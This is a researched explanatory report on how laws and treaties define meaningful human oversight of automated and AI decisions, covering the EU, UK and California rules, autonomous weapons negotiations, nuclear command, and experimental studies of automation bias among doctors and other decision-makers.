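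In February 2026, the EU's data protection regulators, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, called for clarification to make the changes to the rules on automated decisions "meaningful and legally sound", as EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* reports. They said these changes needed fine-tuning, and most strongly opposed a new definition of personal data.

Member states seem to have been more sceptical. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February, and the presidency circulated a revised version in May. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, as it announced in *Digital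 rulebook* (2026), but EDRi's finding covers only the first draft. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and the European Parliament adopt a common text.

### "Effectively overseen"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, scoring creditworthiness, and hiring or dismissing staff. A system with a listed use is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The Act could therefore apply to the woman's claim whether or not an officer read her file.

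Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Its aim, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes it, is "to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The Dutch regulator used it to help work out when human intervention under the GDPR could be meaningful. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

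- understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

A developer can put a stop button on the screen and describe the software's limits in a manual, but only the benefit office can give its officers enough time. Article 26 requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time is not on that list, though an officer with three minutes for each file arguably lacks support. The reference to automation bias is also rather optimistic. The developer must help the overseer remain aware of the bias, but whether awareness reduces it is an empirical question.

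The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people by their faces or other bodily features, usually from a distance and without their taking part. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person would accept 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4%. But if both see the match labeled "98% match" and trust the label, they will tend to make the same errors. The figure could then rise to nearly 20%, and the second person would catch few of the false matches that the first accepted.

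The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can deprive someone of their liberty, while a false match at a stadium that has to follow the rule may only keep a fan out.

Article 14 sets duties for developers and does little for the claimant directly. Under Article 86, if the office bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not require the decision to be solely automated, so she keeps it even if an officer reads the file.

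These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that on 13 May 2026 the member states' permanent representatives confirmed a deal to simplify how the Act takes effect. Under the new timetable, Article 14 applies to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule on the benefit office's refusals.

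### Britain allows first and reviews later

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote its rules on automated decisions. The new Articles 22A to 22D came into force on 5 February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which puts into statute roughly what EU regulators had put into guidance. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

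The British wording is clearer about who counts, but the consequences are milder. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as one from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. Article 22B keeps tighter conditions for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For other data an organisation may automate significant decisions, provided that it follows Article 22C, under which people can:

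- receive information about the decision
- make representations
- obtain human intervention
- contest the decision.

A British benefit office could therefore use software to refuse the woman's claim and then offer her a review by an officer. This right to contest helps only people who use it. If 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and 20 of those 50 claimants ask for a review, 30 errors will remain even if every review is correct.

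Article 22D also lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement is or is not meaningful. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the corresponding part of the Data Protection Act for law enforcement, contains the same power. A minister could use it to exclude ten-second checks, or to allow them when a department falls behind.

Many organisations misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its conclusion that many employers with automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process. A sample of 30 cannot show how common this is, but the finding does make an employer's own statement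 that people take the decisions rather weak evidence.

### The duty to inquire

Article 22C does not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. This could include the benefit reviews for which the Department for Work and Pensions has promised that staff will make all the decisions. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, looks for protection in older public law. (He is not the Huq who argued against a right to a human decision.)

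The duty he relies on comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and had little time to arrange the selection. The education secretary thought this unworkable, partly because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out an earlier plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help, so he had not informed himself adequately.

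Samiul Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on a system's recommendation should also check whether the system is suitable and reliable. In the housing claim, the officer would have to look at the woman's circumstances, and the office would have to find out whether a bank balance is a good guide to what people own. The office's check could reveal a software fault that can't be seen in any single file.

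However, courts apply the duty leniently. They mostly let the authority choose its inquiries and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with them. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law whom Samiul Huq cites, doubts that this is enough and suggests closer review where AI endangers fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more it needs information about the system's reliability to decide rationally. Craig's version would give claimants more certainty. Under the existing standard, each claimant has to persuade a judge that the missing information was vital, and few people who have just lost their housing benefit can afford to bring a case.

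### A committee asks for more

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry that began in July 2025. The report calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Its examples include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

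On automated decisions, the committee wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises the committee's standard as requiring that a reviewer be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. This comes close to requiring what Baum and Laux call complementary judgement, and it is stricter than the wording of Article 22A. Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the British government who wrote in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to disagree and the practical power to act on that disagreement in the time available. He also emphasises the position of the person judged, who may not know that AI played a part.

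The committee's main demands were an AI Bill and a new regulator. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, the committee made 20 formal recommendations. It wants developers and users of high-risk systems to get approval in advance, and organisations to disclose when they use a system that significantly affects people and what they use it for. Disclosure would matter for the right to contest decisions, since people seldom challenge a system they don't know about. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

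### "Primarily" in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output for that decision if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

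The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed and corroborated the output. The notice must include a way to contact a human. On request, the employee gets a description of their own data that the system used. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in a statement published by his office, "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around."

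The word "primarily" covers a manager who glances at a personnel file and then follows the score, which a ban on relying solely on the score would not. The statute does not define the word. If a system's score, a supervisor's report and a customer complaint all support dismissal, it is hard to tell whether the employer relied primarily on the score. The legislature partly addressed this problem through the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

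Corroboration is weaker than it sounds because the reviewer may use the data that produced the output, as well as other evidence such as evaluations, work product or interviews with witnesses. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because her scanner recorded long pauses. A reviewer can confirm the recommendation by finding the pauses in the scanner's log, even if the scanner was broken and recorded them in error. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". That would have been far more likely to reveal the broken scanner, but the final statute does not include those words.

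Successive versions of the bill, shown in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), also changed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", the platforms' term for closing a driver's account. They replaced a copy of the last 12 months of someone's data with a description of it. California generally treats app-based drivers as independent contractors, so the law probably does not protect the drivers in the Uber case. However, "deactivation" still appears in the clause on the burden of proof, so lawyers may dispute whether the law covers them.

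Penalties differ even more than the tests. The California law sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation, so 126 unlawful dismissals would bring $63,000 in penalties, before any damages or legal fees. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that provides other protection from algorithmic management.

A separate set of rules may protect drivers better. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology apply to larger businesses and cover decisions about work for independent contractors, as well as decisions about lending, housing, education and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology for these decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. SB 947 leaves these rules in place.

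The rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The agency dropped that provision, so a business can avoid the rules by having a reviewer who meets these conditions, even if the reviewer nearly always follows the output.

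Where the rules apply, people get advance notice, access to information about the decision, and in many cases a right to opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The agency has in effect let businesses choose between two of the rights that *The right to human decision* distinguishes. Most will presumably choose the appeal, because they then need a person to review only the decisions that people contest.

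### One officer under five tests

The tests differ most in how they treat a reviewer who reads the file and then gives the software's score the most weight. The table compares this reviewer with one who approves without reading the file. Each row is for a decision of a kind that the law in question covers.

| Law | Test | She approves unread | She reads the file but mostly follows the score |
|---|---|---|---|
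| GDPR, Article 22 | "Based solely on automated processing" | Covered, on the regulators' guidance | Covered if an outside agency supplied the score and she "draws strongly" on it; unsettled for in-house scores |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk use; the system must allow people to oversee it effectively | Covered, and the office may be in breach if she lacks training, authority or support | Covered |
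| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "No meaningful human involvement" | Covered, so she or a colleague must be available for a review afterwards | Probably not covered, though a public authority still has a duty to inquire |
| California, SB 947 | Relying "solely" or "primarily" on a system | Unlawful | Lawful if she can corroborate the output and the employer sends the notice |
| California, privacy agency's rules | Technology "replaces or substantially replaces" human decision-making | Covered | Not covered if she understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision |

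Under the GDPR, the British articles and the privacy agency's rules, a claimant's rights can depend on what the officer did between opening the file and clicking the button, which the claimant cannot see. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, and SB 947 places the burden of proof on the employer, so an organisation under either law needs some record of the review. A log showing that an officer kept each refusal open for ten seconds would be strong evidence that she had decided nothing. A log showing ten minutes would be much weaker evidence that she had made the decisions herself, because she could have spent the time finding reasons to agree with the score.

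## Weapons and nuclear arms

None of these laws covers a decision to kill someone in war. The EU's AI Act exempts AI that serves only military purposes, so the main limits come from international humanitarian law. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if they expect it to do excessive harm to civilians. A decision to kill would clearly belong to the non-delegable core under Engin and colleagues' criteria, since it is both coercive and irreversible. States have argued since 2014 about whether to reserve this decision for people, and the rules they have discussed are less strict than reserving it would be.

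### Meaningful control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Diplomats took it up a year later at the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Governments disagreed about what counted as meaningful.

In September 2025, Pakistan's delegation gave one of the clearer explanations of the difference between judgement and control, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21. *Judgement* means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. *Control* is the ability to act on those answers by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack. These are close to the epistemic access and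 causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer.

Negotiators also foresaw rubber-stamping. A July 2024 draft counted a weapon as autonomous if it needed "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed this as a way to close loopholes. EU regulators similarly don't count a token reviewer as human involvement.

### Appropriate judgement

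The United States uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise those levels of judgement. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level varies with the situation and that judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon.

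Suppose an officer could give one of three orders:

1. Attack the six tanks on the bridge, which she has identified herself.
2. Attack any tank in one valley during the next two hours.
3. Attack any tank along the whole front during the next month.

Under the directive, a weapon that can carry out only the first order is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the specific group of targets. The other two orders need an autonomous weapon. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The weapon must also stay within the time and area the commander intended, but the directive sets no maximum for either. If the commander intended a month and the whole front, the third order meets the requirement on time and area, though humanitarian law might still forbid it.

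Supporters of meaningful human control would ask what she could know about the attacks when she gave the order. She might know that the valley contains only enemy tanks and no civilians, but she cannot know which tanks the weapon will find three weeks later or who will be standing next to them. They would therefore reject the third order and might accept the second.

The directive is also easier to change than a treaty or statute because it is the department's own policy. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

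### What the UN talks produced in 2026

On 4 September 2026, a UN group of governmental experts adopted a report that sets out elements of a possible agreement. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the report's description of an autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. Sari points out that the word "capable" could extend the description to sensors and software that merely might contribute to an attack, so states might have to review the legality of these components as parts of a weapon.

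The chair's explanation on the last day, recorded in a United Nations transcript, separates the first order from the other two much as the US directive does. If personnel have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, they have made the selection. If they name only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, the system counts as autonomous.

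Delegates spent much of the week debating whether to write "human judgement and control", as earlier drafts had, or "control and human judgment", as the final report does. Israel supported the change because people could read the older phrase as requiring continuous control of a weapon in operation. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, Israel's delegate argued that people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Britain added that human mechanisms are only one form of control that armed forces use. Portugal and Pakistan wanted to keep the older order because the new one could allow control without a person. For instance, an automatic limit on the area in which a weapon operates might count as control.

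The report also omits several safeguards from the June draft, as Hankyoreh 21 found by comparing the two:

- The workings of a weapon should be sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.
- Nobody may use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires.
- A weapon in operation may not substantially change its targets or mission limits without a person's action or approval.
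- States should limit the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself.

One earlier draft had already dropped the demand for predictability, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) had asked for its return. In September, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" were unclear. Turkey said that nobody could realistically demand absolute predictability from a learning system, and Pakistan replied that it had not asked for that.

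The United States opposed the clause on anticipating effects because another clause already required compliance with international law. That is a fair point about the clause's legal force, but the shorter text gives less guidance to an officer choosing between the second order and the third. Only the omitted clause would have directly required her to be able to foresee what the weapon will do.

The treaty's members met again in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Seven states, including Austria and Brazil, proposed that they should. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Any one of the 128 members can block a decision. On 21 November, they gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an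 instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they will not decide whether it should be binding until the drafting is finished. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia maintains that existing law is enough.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

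The General Assembly decides by majority, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions on this subject are not binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross counted 164 states behind Austria's 2023 resolution, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives almost the same number for 2026. Some observers want willing states to negotiate outside the consensus rule. Governments banned anti-personnel mines that way in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could change what most armies consider acceptable, but would leave several of the main producers free to keep making them.

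### When there are only seconds

The best military argument for letting a machine decide comes from defence. At the September session, Ireland proposed that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, too soon for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

Suppose a missile will hit a ship in 15 seconds and an officer needs 30 seconds to understand the situation. If the defences wait for her approval, the crew may die. If she approves at once to save them, she has exercised no judgement. Requiring her approval makes the ship less safe, and it protects nobody on the other side because the defences are firing at a missile.

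The Red Cross reasonably replies that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ship's captain can decide beforehand when to switch the defences on, what they may fire at and for how long. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory correction. The captain still makes a real decision, even though she makes it before the missile appears. In the same session, the Red Cross insisted that such limits must be compulsory, and it wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, which remain military objects. A school that soldiers have occupied, by contrast, may be full of children again by the time the weapon arrives.

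Directive 3000.09 also treats defence separately, exempting some weapons from senior review if people supervise them and they protect crewed ships or bases against attacks that leave little time to respond. The need to respond within seconds is a convincing reason for autonomy in these cases, but a much weaker one for a weapon that searches for people. ICRC (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

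Attackers may also need speed, because an enemy who selects targets by machine would otherwise strike first. But this is a stronger reason to seek rules that bind both sides than to give up on rules. If it justified letting machines select targets, it would also justify abandoning almost any restraint that an enemy ignores.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Officers may also have too little time because a machine has given them too many targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war in Gaza. According to them, the army approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred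 names and finding about 90% correct.

The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One told the Guardian that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 errors, although the army did not attack everyone on it. Checking the target's sex would catch an error only if the system had marked a woman. A man with no connection to Hamas would pass. Most of the errors that mattered would have been of this kind, and the reviewer would have missed nearly all of them. More time would have helped only if the officers had also had other evidence to examine and permission to reject a name.

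The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to verify independently that each target complied with international law and the military's own rules.

The two accounts contradict each other about what the software did. They conflict less directly about the checks, because the military described what its rules required and the officers described what they had done. Six anonymous witnesses cannot establish how the whole army worked, and officers may not have followed the rules. Records of how long each review took and how many names reviewers rejected would be better evidence than either account.

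### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed in general terms that both countries should develop military AI prudently.

The commitment covers only one decision. It does not mention the systems that detect an attack, assess it or suggest a response, and it does not apply to conventional weapons. The statement is not a treaty, and it does not define control or provide a way to check compliance. Both leaders probably gave up little by making it, since neither had an interest in letting software start a nuclear war. But it set a shared minimum on a subject where the two governments had agreed on almost nothing.

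The earlier US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning. The Lima statement would allow software to assess that warning without anyone checking the assessment independently. The president would then have formal authority over the decision, but much of the real authority would belong to whoever designed the software.

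In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy goes beyond the Lima statement by covering how decisions are carried out, but it binds only the United States. A year later the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Like its resolutions on autonomous weapons, it is not binding.

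### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to set contractual limits on the Pentagon's use of its Claude models, which the Pentagon was already using on classified networks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses and refused restrictions. It said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

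The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the military should do now than about who could guarantee it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might later be important for defence. On surveillance, he argued that existing law lets the government buy detailed records about people, which AI could combine on a huge scale. A promise to act lawfully would not prevent that, and it would guarantee little about weapons, because directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can revise.

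The Pentagon's position also has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not a software company's managers, and a commander needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool during an operation. However, the government went well beyond declining the contract terms by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage and other interference.

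Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws and got opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked for a rehearing. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

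The cases concern free speech and procurement, so neither court had to decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill. But the appeals court's reasoning could affect who sets the limits. If a supplier's influence over its model counts as a security risk, other companies have a reason to accept "all lawful uses" and leave the question of human judgement to a directive that the customer wrote and can waive.

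## Controlled experiments on people who decide with AI

The Pentagon's directive, the EU's AI Act and California's law on dismissals all depend on a person noticing when a machine is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge predicted that the operators of automated industrial plants would do this badly. She observed that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, and then leave the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

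Bainbridge expected trouble because people lose skills they don't use. An operator who has only watched for years may be close to a beginner when they have to take over. Even a motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. If a computer decides well because it weighs more information than a person can, the person cannot check the decision as it happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never practise.

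Benefit officers and radiologists who work through every case still get some practice, so the prediction that skills fade fits them less well than it fits people who watch a control panel. Most experiments have tested only whether they notice wrong advice, which researchers can do in an afternoon, because testing whether their skills fade would take years.

### When the advice is wrong

In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose whether to read ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received the recommendations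 unchanged, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unchanged advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large.

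This is relevant to the AI Act's aim that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Twenty hours of training did not prevent that bias in these physicians. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it could not test whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations with and without AI assistance. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In some, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted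 ones. The unassisted doctors could not look anything up, so the comparison favours the assistant, and the authors' affiliations include the assistant's maker.

The assistant also ran unseen during the unassisted consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Some illnesses look like others, so doctors and software can make the same mistake independently. Counting every shared mistake as automation bias would have attributed to the software more than twice as many errors as it could have caused. The remaining difference of 17 points may be due to chance.

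*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results of *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had written but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

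A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. The table shows how often readers rated a mammogram correctly and how often they called a falsely marked brain scan unremarkable.

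| Readers' experience | Mammograms, correct suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Same scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Part of the drop on mammograms may again reflect harder images, because the experiment compared results on different mammograms. The brain scan experiment doesn't have that problem, but only nine readers took part. Experience helped in both experiments, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that experienced staff will catch the software's mistakes, because these readers gained their experience by reading images without AI. Bainbridge worried that automation removes this kind of practice.

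### Good advice that people waste

People also fail to use advice that is better than their own judgement. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their ordinary reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

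Written cases suit a language model because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. But the physicians had the same text, and access to a good model was not enough to improve their performance.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) offers one explanation. In this experiment, 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimated probabilities and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The history improved their assessments. The AI's estimates improved them when the AI was confident but worsened them when it was unsure, with no improvement on average.

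Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence by the rules of probability. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than it deserved, and they behaved as though it were independent of their own. To see why independence matters, suppose pneumonia is as likely as not before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist sees a shadow that raises the odds to 4 to 1 in favour, and the AI gives the same odds. If the two judgements are independent, she should multiply the odds and arrive at 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its answer adds no new evidence and she should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

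Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, as long as people make these mistakes, the best arrangement for accuracy would send cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and seldom to a radiologist using AI. Some patients would then have no human reader, which would be unacceptable for the gravest diagnoses under several of the arguments for reserving decisions to people.

### Prejudice and the right to intervene

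*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) examined whether people correct a machine's prejudices, in an experiment with 554 online workers. Each worker read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss trial or be arrested if released. Only some workers saw a risk score. Those who did still predicted less accurately than the score, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's.

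The score also raised participants' estimates more strongly for black defendants and lowered them more strongly for white ones. An auditor who examined only the software could not have found this disparity, because it arose from how people used the score. The participants were not judges and no defendant's freedom was at stake, so we cannot infer from the experiment how large the effect is in court.

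Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for a study by the European Commission's research centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received grades for the applicants from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

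Participants followed the two systems equally often, despite a warning that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. They somewhat favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) says the results suggest that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

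Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic AI still reversed which gender they favoured. An inspector who saw the 45% override rate would miss this influence and conclude that participants were making up their own minds. Overrides scattered across all sorts of cases leave a consistent influence in one direction largely intact.

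That makes it difficult to apply a proposal in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In it, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should treat the system as if it operated autonomously. The override rate is a poor measure of this reliance. Comparing the staff's decisions with those of colleagues who work without the system would be much better.

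In interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they saw their job as representing their employer and would put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation. Sterz and colleagues would say that these overseers had causal power but not always fitting intentions.

Letting people intervene can also make them more likely to use the machine. In an experiment that Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The estimates were almost identical, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the model, and the share was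 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust it.

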